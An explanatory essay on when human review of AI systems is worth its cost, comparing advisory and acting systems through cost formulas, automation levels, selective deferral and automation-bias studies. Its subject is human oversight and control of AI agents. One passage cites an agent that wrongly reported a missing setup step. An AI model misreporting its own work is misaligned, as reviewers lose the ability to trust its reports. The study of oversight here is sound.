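# When human review of AI is worth its cost: systems that advise and systems that act

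## What changes when a system acts instead of advising

In human review of AI, a person checks what an AI system proposes or does and has the power to change it. For example, doctors check suggested diagnoses, loan officers check credit scores, and programmers check code. How much the check can achieve depends on what would happen without it. An advisory system produces output, such as a risk score or a draft letter, that has no effect until a person acts on it. An acting system carries out its own decisions, such as sending the letter, blocking a payment or deleting a file, whether or not a person checks them. Many newer acting systems are agents, AI models that work through a task in several steps and use tools that change things in the world.

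Review also has drawbacks. It takes the reviewer's time, delays cases that needed no correction, and gives the reviewer a chance to spoil an output that was right. Whether a check is worth having therefore depends on the size of its benefits and drawbacks, some of which change when the system acts. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, treats drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency.

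### One prescription, five arrangements

A patient takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and has a week's supply left. The pharmacy sends the clinic an electronic renewal request. Before anyone approves it, someone should check that the patient's blood pressure is under control, that recent blood tests show working kidneys and normal potassium, and that the patient is not pregnant, because the drug can injure a fetus. The clinic can use software at this point in at least five ways.

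An advisory system can show information without acting on it. At the Mayo Clinic, prescription renewal requests used to reach physicians with no clinical data attached. *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2025) describes a display directly below the request that marks blood-pressure readings and laboratory results with a green tick or a red cross, depending on whether they are recent enough and within set limits. For patients of childbearing age, the tool also checks for a positive pregnancy test in the past year. Some physicians worried that a red cross obliged them to deal with the missing item, and the project team answered that the display was for their awareness only. If the physician does nothing, the prescription isn't renewed and the patient runs out of tablets.

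Software can also recommend an action, such as "renew for 90 days" or "repeat the potassium test first". The physician still writes and sends the prescription, so if the physician does nothing, no prescription is sent, as before. But the physician can now make a mistake by accepting a wrong recommendation.

A third possibility is that the system drafts an action for a person to approve. For a prescription renewal, it fills in the drug, dose and quantity, and nothing leaves the clinic until someone clicks once to send it. Approving can take less effort than refusing. On the Surescripts network, which carries electronic prescriptions in the United States, a denial must come with a reason or a reason code, while a plain approval needs neither, according to Surescripts' *RxRenewal*. Aviation researchers use the term "management by consent" for machine actions that need the operator's agreement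 first, and Olson and Sarter (2001) studied it with airline pilots in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. A designer also has to decide what happens if the person doesn't respond. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing AI agents inside companies, approval lets the action continue and rejection ends it. If the approver doesn't respond in time, the system either ends the action or holds it.

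When the system acts unless stopped, silence counts as approval. The physician gets a message that the renewal will go to the pharmacy at five o'clock, with a button to cancel it. A physician who is on leave, or who never opens the message, has in effect agreed. Something similar happens with ordinary prescriptions. *CancelRx Case Study* explains that when a doctor stops a drug in the clinic's records and nobody tells the pharmacy, the pharmacy may go on dispensing it. CancelRx is an electronic message that deactivates the prescription at the pharmacy.

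Finally, the system can act and report afterwards. The renewal goes out at once, and the physician receives a list of the day's renewals in the evening. If the physician doesn't read it, the patient still takes the tablets. Even a physician who reads it promptly can only limit the consequences of a renewal that has already gone out.

The main difference between advice and action is what happens when the person does nothing. The American Medical Association uses much the same test to grade autonomous software in its billing codes. Under *CPT Appendix S*, as revised in May 2026, a Level I system makes a recommendation that a clinician must implement or reject. A Level II system must allow a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens. A Level III system starts treatment itself, and the treatment continues unless a clinician steps in.

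Surescripts has a stricter rule for renewals. Software may not answer a request without allowing the receiver to review it, except to refuse it in certain cases, such as when the patient has died. A pilot in Utah does let an AI system renew some prescriptions. Refusing a renewal can also do harm. A patient without blood-pressure tablets is at risk, and with an advisory system that risk continues for as long as the request waits.

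### Stages and levels

Engineers were sorting arrangements like these decades ago. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined it in 2000 into a model of types and levels of automation, a line of descent that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces down to present-day AI agents. In paraphrase, the scale runs:

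1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts and reports only if the person asks.
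9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

On the ten-level scale, a recommended renewal is at level 4, a draft at 5, a renewal that goes out unless someone stops it at 6, and one that goes out with a report at 7. Between 5 and 6, the default changes from not sending the renewal to sending it, but the numbering doesn't mark this step as bigger than the others.

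The Mayo display is harder to place on the scale. It offers no options, which puts it at the bottom, but it does a good part of the physician's work. The 2000 model deals with this by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. For the renewal, the stages are fetching the readings and test results; comparing them with the limits; choosing renewal, a shorter renewal or refusal; and sending the answer to the pharmacy. The Mayo display is highly automated in gathering and partly automated in analysis, and it leaves the choice entirely to the physician.

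Machines have long carried out decisions that people make. In *Scenario*, a description of clinic workflow from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the e-prescribing system transmits an approved renewal automatically, and nobody would call that system autonomous. It becomes an acting system in the worrying sense only when it also makes the choice and no person reviews that choice before it is carried out. If the software sends the draft, it is an acting system under a human check, but as with advice, nothing happens unless a person approves.

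Some researchers criticize the scale. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to full automation implies that more of one means less of the other. He argues that designers should seek high levels of both. For example, a renewal system could handle most requests by itself while the physician sets its limits, sees its queue and can halt it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who work with realistic simulators of complex processes, report that human-factors models have been of little use in predicting how people and automation perform.

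*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) replaces the ten levels with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its most useful point is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. The same model, with the same information about lisinopril, could be used with the user in any of the five roles.

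### Omissions, speed, undoing and reach

Suppose the patient's potassium test is eight months overdue and the software fails to flag it. A physician who has the request open, with or without a draft answer, has a chance to notice the gap, but one reading the evening list does not, because the list shows only renewals that went out. The first person to notice may be the patient, or a laboratory technician months later. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, from October 2026, concludes that overseers of such systems may need to know the system's current state, the actions it has already taken, the steps it intends next and the conditions for stopping it. A record of actions taken covers only part of this. To find the omissions, someone has to compare that record with what should have happened.

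Speed also matters because a wrong draft does no damage while it waits for review, and a system that acts removes that wait. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats the superhuman speed and scale of agents as a practical obstacle to real-time oversight, and adds that some actions may be impossible to undo. Requiring approval restores the wait, but it also stalls whatever depends on the held step. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that traces which planned actions depend on which, so that those that don't depend on the held step can continue. An agent waiting for a signature on the lisinopril could meanwhile book the blood test.

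It is harder than it looks to tell whether anyone can undo an error. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the actions of software agents into five classes, from calls that change nothing to effects such as disclosure, which no backup can reverse. They set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. A prescription renewal fails the last condition as soon as the pharmacy receives it. After that, people can only compensate for the error, for example with a cancellation, a phone call to the patient or an urgent blood test, and Waghmare and Sufi warn that serious harm can come before the compensation does. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undoing by its consequences as well as by the command, since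 reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a published release. Similarly, cancelling a prescription does not remove the pills a patient already has.

A single error can also affect more cases when a system acts. For example, an update might cause the system to misread potassium results from one laboratory. If the system only advises, each physician has a chance to catch the mistake, and one of them may well call the laboratory. A system that acts can repeat the mistake for every affected patient overnight. Because the errors are identical, they form a pattern that people can find if they look for it, and one repair fixes them all, whereas the separate mistakes of a hundred physicians have to be found one by one.

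### Names for errors

In patient safety, an error of commission is doing something wrong, and an error of omission is failing to do the right thing (PSNet, *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors*, 2019). Renewing lisinopril for a pregnant patient is an error of commission, while never ordering the overdue potassium test is one of omission.

Research on automation also uses "omission" and "commission" for the mistakes of people who rely on a machine, which can cause confusion. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) defines an omission error as overlooking a problem because the system gave no alert, and a commission error as following a wrong recommendation. In its experiment, the wrong recommendation was a warning against a safe drug, so users made a commission error by not prescribing it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* applies the same definitions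 to hiring. The patient-safety meaning fits better for a system that acts, since there may be no user to mislead.

Warnings can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a warning about something safe, such as an alert for an allergy the patient does not have. A miss is the absence of a warning about something dangerous, as when no alert appears for the pregnant patient. If the user trusts the system, misses can lead to omission errors and false alarms to commission errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Alert fatigue has the opposite effect, making people respond less to warnings after they have seen too many, as when a physician dismisses the tenth allergy alert of the morning unread.

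### Names for reviews

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | A person must approve an action before it takes effect | The physician signs each renewal before it goes out |
| Retrospective review | A person checks an action after it has taken effect | The physician reads the evening list |
| Sampled review | A person checks only a chosen fraction of actions | A pharmacist rereads one renewal in twenty |
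| Escalation | The system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it | With no potassium result on file, the request goes to the physician |
| Autonomy tier | A class of cases or actions for which a rule fixes the amount of human review | Unchanged doses get a sample check, changed doses need a signature |

A chance to veto fits neither of the first two rows, because the person can stop the action before it takes effect but does not have to approve it. Autonomy tiers are older than AI. In the workflow that AHRQ describes, for example, some renewals go to the physician's task list, and office staff approve others under a protocol.

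Writers on agents use other names for much the same kinds of review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes "in-the-loop" approval checkpoints, "on-the-loop" monitoring and batch review, chosen according to the risk and reversibility of the action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes approval before execution, review after execution, and escalation triggers. In that paper, review after execution can mean inspecting a result before the agent commits it, such as an edited file that is not yet part of the shared program. In the table's terms, that may still be prior review, because the effect that matters has not happened yet.

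The remaining terms describe what reviewers do. A person overrides the system by rejecting or ignoring its recommendation, rightly or wrongly, as when a physician declines a renewal the system advised. The approval rate is the share of proposed actions that reviewers let through. Surescripts distinguishes approvals, approvals with a different number of refills, and replacements with other changes, so anyone comparing approval rates needs to know which of these were counted as approvals. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. A false correction is a change a reviewer makes to a correct output, such as halving a correct dose.

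Reviewers with the same approval rate can have very different catch rates. If five of 100 drafted renewals are wrong, a physician who rejects exactly those five has an approval rate of 95% and a catch rate of 100%. A colleague who rejects five good drafts and approves the rest also has an approval rate of 95%, but has a catch rate of zero and makes five false corrections.

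## The arithmetic of a review step

Suppose an AI system pays a company's supplier invoices, and the company is considering whether a clerk should check each payment before it goes out. Six quantities matter:

- p is the system's error rate.
- d is the clerk's catch rate.
- L is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- c is the cost of one review.
- f is the rate of false corrections, meaning the share of correct payments that the clerk wrongly changes.
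- M is the loss from each false correction.

Without the clerk, the company loses p·L per payment on average. With the clerk, it spends c on every payment, loses L whenever the clerk misses an error, and loses M whenever the clerk spoils a correct payment. That averages c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·M. Review pays when this sum is smaller than p·L, which simplifies to:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs. Solving for p gives the break-even error rate:

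(c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M)

In an invented example, a wrong payment costs $2,000, a review costs $5, and the clerk spoils 1% of correct payments at $200 each. If the clerk catches half of the errors, review breaks even when the system gets about 0.7% of payments wrong (7/1,002). If the clerk catches 14%, the break-even error rate is about 2.5% (7/282). When the system gets 2% of payments wrong, the better clerk prevents $20 of loss per payment at a cost of $6.96. The weaker clerk costs the same but prevents only $5.60, so the company loses an average of $1.36 on each payment it checks. At this error rate, a clerk must catch more than about 17% of errors for review to be worth its cost.

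Review can cost far more than $5. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft of it. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can be at most about 3.7 times faster, however good the drafts are.

### Before or after the action

Prior review delays every payment, right or wrong. Let w be the cost of that wait, such as a lost discount for paying early. Retrospective review avoids the wait, but the money has already gone when the clerk finds the error, and the company recovers only a share r of the loss. If the clerk is equally good at both, prior review prevents p·d·L per payment and retrospective review prevents p·d·L·r. The cost of the clerk is the same either way, so prior review is better only when:

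p·d·L·(1 − r) > w

With a 2% error rate and a clerk who catches half of the errors, p·d·L is $20. If waiting costs $4 per payment, the net gain over no review is as follows.

| Share of the loss the company can recover | Prior review | Retrospective review |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (a regular supplier credits the mistake) | $9.04 | $12.04 |
| 80% | $9.04 | $9.04 |
| 50% | $9.04 | $3.04 |
| 0% (the money went to a fraudster) | $9.04 | −$6.96 |

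Every row has the same clerk, system and error rate. Only the chance of repair differs, and that difference is enough to make retrospective review go from the best arrangement to worse than no review. In the last row, the clerk finds errors that nobody can fix, although the company may still learn from them.

The value of r depends on the type of action. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course partway through a task, argues that a better model cannot lower the cost of undoing an action it has already taken. Better tools, such as a payment system that lets the company recall a transfer, can lower that cost.

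The share of actions that can't be undone depends on whether one counts the tools available to agents or the actions agents take. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings classed 21.5% of 536 agent tools as irreversible, or 57% of the 203 tools that change anything. These ratings are uncertain. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible. The two findings are compatible because a catalogue can list many dangerous tools that agents seldom use. If the 0.8% figure held for a company's own agents, reviewing every irreversible action beforehand would delay about eight actions in a thousand.

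Recovery also gets harder with time. In tests on files, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy also erased whatever a colleague had written since. Merging the versions saved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone still had to resolve overlapping edits. The value of r for a retrospective review therefore depends partly on how soon the review happens.

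The calculation so far assumes that the clerk catches the same share of errors before and after an action. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX*, without measuring catch rates, that people often find it much easier to judge the result of an action than the code or command that will produce it. If so, reviewers should catch more errors afterwards. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of errors beforehand and 70% afterwards, and the company can repair 80% of the loss from those caught afterwards. Review beforehand then prevents 50% of the loss from errors and review afterwards repairs 56%, so reviewing afterwards is better even if waiting for approval costs nothing. The GoEX software adds an undo function where it can and otherwise limits the agent's permissions, for instance by letting it read email but not send it. In the formula, undo raises r, and tighter permissions lower L.

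### Advice needs a different comparison

The formula assumes that the action goes ahead if nobody checks it. With an advisory system, nothing happens until a person acts, so the company has three arrangements to compare: the person alone, the person with the AI, and the AI alone. The value of the advice is how much better the person does with the AI than without it, and the value of the person's involvement is how much better the two do together than the AI does alone. Either value can be negative while the other is positive.

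In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) measured all three. They paid online participants to classify statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false, with or without an assessment from OpenAI's GPT-4o. People alone were right 68.9% of the time and people with the AI 72.3%, so the advice helped. But the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Each statement has only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. The one-point gap therefore means that, per thousand statements, people changed about ten more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In an earlier round, people with the AI scored 73.5%, level with the AI alone, so the safer conclusion is that they added nothing overall. Participants also spent about 45 seconds on each statement.

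Overconfidence explained most of the shortfall. In the first round, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1. These participants were laypeople, but earlier work on radiologists found that distrust of the AI was the main problem.

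### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced the same problem with deliveries of parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the rule that the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming gave in his book *Out of the Crisis*. Under this rule, a factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. It inspects every part if the share of bad parts is above this ratio, and none if the share is below it.

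In Deming's example, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. A bad circuit cost $30 to fix later, so testing would break even if 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, so testing wasted almost the whole $0.30 each time, or $17.76 per television with its 60 circuits. In a department store, by contrast, checking every transaction saved money. A check cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%, and 0.1% of transactions had mistakes.

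Deming's ratio is the break-even formula for a perfect inspector, who catches every error and spoils nothing (d = 1 and f = 0). For the invoices, it gives a break-even error rate of 5/2,000, or 0.25%. If the clerk in fact catches 14% of errors, that rate is ten times too low. The rule also assumes that a later test exposes every bad part, which is often untrue of AI output, where an error such as a wrong payment may never be discovered.

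The rule is "all or none" because, when every item has the same error rate, each additional inspection changes the expected total cost by the same amount, so either every inspection is worth making or none is. Deming also required the supplier's process to be stable, a condition that matters for AI. Even a company that chooses no inspection must check enough parts to know that the process is still stable.

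An AI reviewer that knew how much time checks and missed errors would take behaved much as Deming prescribed. In Lijo's experiment, a Claude model checked financial briefs by looking up figures in company filings. The instructions counted each of the nine possible lookups as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error. When told the true error rate, the model made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, and it switched from none to nine between error rates of 2% and 5%. This was not quite the best policy, since a single lookup caught about a third of the errors.

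The same ratio appears in *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), which models a reader who can trust a paper, verify it or ignore it. Verifying beats trusting when the chance of error is at least the cost of checking divided by the damage from a false result. Verifying beats ignoring only when the chance that the paper is right is at least the cost of checking divided by the value of a true result. If checking costs $5, a false result does $2,000 of damage and a true one is worth $50, the reader should verify when the error rate is between 0.25% and 90%. Above 90%, the reader should ignore the paper. If checking is expensive enough, no error rate justifies it, and the reader should either trust the paper or ignore it.

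### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

Deming's rule treats every item the same. A company can do better if it can tell risky payments from safe ones. The classic work is Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, on machines that sort patterns into classes and may "reject" a case instead of classifying it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes the cost version of Chow's rule, in which the machine abstains when the expected loss from its own answer is greater than the cost of rejecting. In effect, each case has its own error rate, and a person reviews the cases whose rate is above break-even.

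Suppose the 2% error rate comes from a mixture. Of 1,000 payments, 100 are doubtful, perhaps because the supplier is new or the scan is poor, and 16 of those are wrong. Among the 900 routine payments only 4 are wrong. With the same costs as before, the net gain from review is:

| The clerk checks | Clerk who catches 50% | Clerk who catches 14% |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | $0 | $0 |
| All 1,000 payments | $13,040 | −$1,360 |
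| Only the 100 doubtful payments | $15,332 | $3,812 |

Checking only the doubtful payments is best with either clerk. The error rate among them is 16%, far above both clerks' break-even rates, while the rate among routine payments is 0.44%, below both. Even the weaker clerk is clearly worth the cost when checking only the doubtful tenth of payments, though not when checking all of them.

All this depends on the system flagging the payments most likely to be wrong. If the flags were random, the 100 flagged payments would contain about two errors, and the better clerk would be worth only $1,304 on them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI tools in regulated firms, reports that reviewers had to check all of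 a tool's output when it gave no indication of confidence. When it cited sources and stated its confidence, they could stay within a set error tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations while checking 49% of the output. Having the tool also verify itself reduced the share they checked only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long and exceeded the error tolerance.

Chow's rule sets the same penalty for handing over any case, but a person may handle some cases better than others. "Learning to defer" allows for this. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together, a classifier that answers and a rejector that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The penalty for deferring can include both the expert's mistakes and a fixed penalty for asking, as in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning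 to Defer* (2024). Suppose the system has the same 10% chance of error on two invoices, while the clerk has a 3% chance of error on the first and a 15% chance on the second. Only the first should go to the clerk.

In the fact-checking experiment, selective review beat both uniform rules. Agarwal and colleagues let the AI decide when it was confident and sent a statement to a person when the AI put the chance of its being true between 33% and 69%. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% when people decided everything with its help. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.7%, when people judged the doubtful statements without seeing the AI's assessment, so the gain came from dividing the work between people and the AI.

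Better models shrink this gain. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, based on how the earlier participants responded to AI assessments. They estimate accuracy of 86.4% for the model alone, 83.0% if people made every decision with its help, and 86.7% if people decided only the doubtful cases. Those cases make up 13.9% of the statements, so people would make roughly 40 checks for each additional correct answer, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o. At $5 a check, reviewing the doubtful cases would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than about $200.

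A person doesn't have to examine all of a doubtful case either. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied assessments made up of ten aspects. Predictions that used human judgments on three well-chosen aspects and AI judgments on the rest matched predictions that used human judgments on all ten. The human judgments came from existing reviews, so nobody has yet shown that a live reviewer who sees only three aspects would judge them equally well.

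### When one person serves many agents

The cost c includes the value of the other work the reviewer could have done, which grows as agents multiply. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which pushes companies to deploy agents unchecked and let hidden risks build up. The break-even formula doesn't include the cost of producing the output, so a $5 check of a 2% risk is worth the same after invoices become cheaper to process. The pressure to skip checks comes from the volume of work. If the number of payments grows tenfold, a company needs ten times as many clerks to check them all. Otherwise, checking one payment means leaving another unchecked.

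When the number of reviewers is fixed, they should spend their time where it prevents the most loss per hour, which may mean skipping some checks that would be worthwhile on their own. This is difficult when nobody knows which tasks the AI does badly. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes an algorithm that learns which tasks most need human checking as results come in, and shifts a fixed budget towards them.

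An agent can also wait for missing information, search for it or ask a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that rely on the same person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent lacks one piece of information. A purchasing agent, for instance, may not know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they do, and that a search has a 50% chance of finding the answer if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. At some point asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

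The best time to ask depends on more than the agent's uncertainty. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because it can carry on while it waits for an answer. Each question also delays the others, and Wang and colleagues show that, as a result, no ranking calculated for each agent separately is always optimal. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Over 864 simulated cases, it cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for asking, and came within 0.07% of the best possible cost. But the model assumes that every human answer is correct, so it accounts for the demand on human attention and not for the catch rate.

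### Where the assumptions fail

A company rarely knows p. By Lijo's rule of thumb, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given threshold if it checks a number of cases equal to about three divided by that threshold and finds no errors. For a break-even rate of 0.7%, that is nearly 430 payments. If the model changes, the count starts again. The error rate may also change within a single job. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) examines a programming session in which an agent looked for a file in the wrong place although an earlier search had located it, and later reported that a setup step was missing although the code it had read contained it. If one error makes another more likely, a supervisor should check more closely for a while after the first.

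Being wrong about p does more damage when it makes the AI seem more reliable than it is. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error and the truth was 30%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Based on the values in its instructions, believing the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to errors. In Lijo's mathematical model, which assumes that errors take five minutes to find on average, believing an AI is ten times more reliable than it is can waste up to 33.5 minutes per task, compared with about 7 minutes for believing it is ten times less reliable.

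The formula also treats d as fixed for each reviewer, but it depends on effort. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error rises with checking time, quickly at first, then more slowly. Suppose an error takes ten minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and ten hours if it escapes. A reviewer who minimizes total time spends 12 minutes on each draft when 10% contain errors, and catches 92% of them. At an error rate of 2%, the same reviewer spends about 4 minutes and catches 58%, and at 1%, under a minute and catches 15%. The share of drafts that go out with an error is 0.85% in all three cases. Over this range, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, even though the reviewer is neither lazy nor biased. People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which Lijo's experiment could not test.

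Review quickly loses its value when the catch rate falls along with the error rate. Suppose the invoice system's error rate improves from 2% to 1%, and the clerk's catch rate drops from 50% to 25%. The loss that review prevents falls from $20 per payment to $5, which no longer covers the review's cost of about $7. If the catch rate had stayed at 50%, review would have prevented a loss of $10 per payment and still covered its cost.

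Reviewers may also have different stakes from their employer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs the effort of checking against personal gains and losses. A clerk may face $100 worth of trouble over a wrong payment. If a check takes $5 of effort and spares the clerk only $1 of trouble on average, the clerk will skip it, even though it would save the company $20. Huang and colleagues find that a small difference in skill at checking can move a worker from careful verification to none. A better AI can therefore lower the quality of some workers' output, because they stop checking.

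A person and an AI that rely on the same information tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent, and the reviewer is least likely to notice the errors that review is meant to catch. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that a person who combined their own judgment with the AI's perfectly would always add something. But people who overlook the shared information count it twice, and once the AI is good enough, they make the result worse than the AI's alone. If the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the person. Sending only doubtful cases to people can also change their judgment. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding doubtful AI predictions partly protected clinicians from bad advice. But when clinicians learned that the AI had abstained, they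 missed significantly more of the conditions that were present.

The system's errors may also share a cause. If 20 wrong payments have 20 separate causes, a clerk who catches half of them will almost never miss all 20. If an update has made the system misread one supplier's invoices, the clerk may either catch all 20 or miss all 20, with an even chance of each. The expected loss is 10 wrong payments in both cases, but a company that could absorb 10 might not survive 20. As with the misread potassium results, though, a shared cause is easier to find. A clerk who looks at only one payment in 20 has a 64% chance of drawing at least one of the wrong ones.

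L is often the hardest quantity to estimate, because there is no agreed price for a leaked medical record or an injured patient. The formula can still show how large L must be for review to pay. At a 2% error rate, review by the better clerk pays if an error costs more than $696, and review by the weaker clerk pays if it costs more than $2,486. A manager who can't put a price on an error may still be sure that it costs more than $696. Lijo does a similar calculation for a published experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly. They finished 11.5 minutes sooner than colleagues without it but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The AI was therefore worth using on that task only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

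## Experiments that compare advice with automatic execution

A company can often estimate the terms in these formulas only by trying both advice and automatic execution. Researchers have made similar comparisons by giving people the same task with systems that did more or less of the work. The experiments cover simulated cockpits and control rooms, drug orders in hospitals, and insulin pumps.

### The lumberjack effect

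In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Most of the experiments used students in laboratory simulations. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes on a later stage of a task or does more of the work within a stage.

Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means it got worse with every step. While the automation worked, the average score was +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand again, the average was −0.34 across nine. The researchers call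 this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Ranks show only the direction of a change, so a manager can't use these scores to estimate how much worse people would do.

People also tended to be less aware of what was going on as automation increased. The average score for awareness across 11 experiments was −0.29. Awareness fell in five of them, stayed the same in four and improved in two.

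The losses were largest when automation went from only gathering or analysing information to also selecting an action. Six of the experiments compared these two kinds of system, and their average score was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 is based on only two experiments, because the other four did not test a return to manual work. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose an action themselves understand the situation better, which makes it easier for them to take over.

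This boundary comes earlier than the one between advice and action. For the lisinopril renewal, it is where the system goes from showing ticks and crosses to recommending a 90-day renewal. A physician who receives recommendations may already be giving less attention to the test results, even though every prescription still needs a signature.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment on the final stage, carrying out the action. Participants acting as pilots worked by hand, with partial automation, or with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided when to release the weapon. Tracking errors were highest when pilots worked by hand. Pilots responded faster to the things they had to monitor under partial automation than under full automation. The paper recommends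 leaving weapon release to the pilot based on performance alone.

### Expert crews in a nuclear control room

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 pooled experiments had participants who weren't students, and that those four show little of the lumberjack pattern. Every score is zero in the experiment with air traffic controllers. The experiment with airline pilots has a score only for routine performance, which improved with automation.

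Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized procedure system. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the crews' awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

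Three of the four researchers behind the 2014 analysis helped write a reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues point out that the simulated failure was in a valve in the plant's pressure relief system, while the computerized procedures kept working. A system that helps crews deal with faults, and doesn't itself fail, might well make them better at it. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition. To test awareness, the experimenters asked how important each plant reading was, but an operator also needs to know the reading itself, such as whether a valve is open or closed. The crews' ratings of how far "out of the loop" they had been did follow the lumberjack pattern.

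In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their earlier conclusion. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), they argue that researchers have been unclear about what counts as an automation failure, and they use three aviation safety events to challenge narrow definitions.

The objection about the valve matters most for human review, because a reviewer has to cope with a system that is wrong, which the nuclear crews never had to do. The 2014 analysis is only slightly closer to the reviewer's problem. In its failure tests, the automation stopped working altogether, which is easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer. Neither side's evidence shows how often reviewers catch errors.

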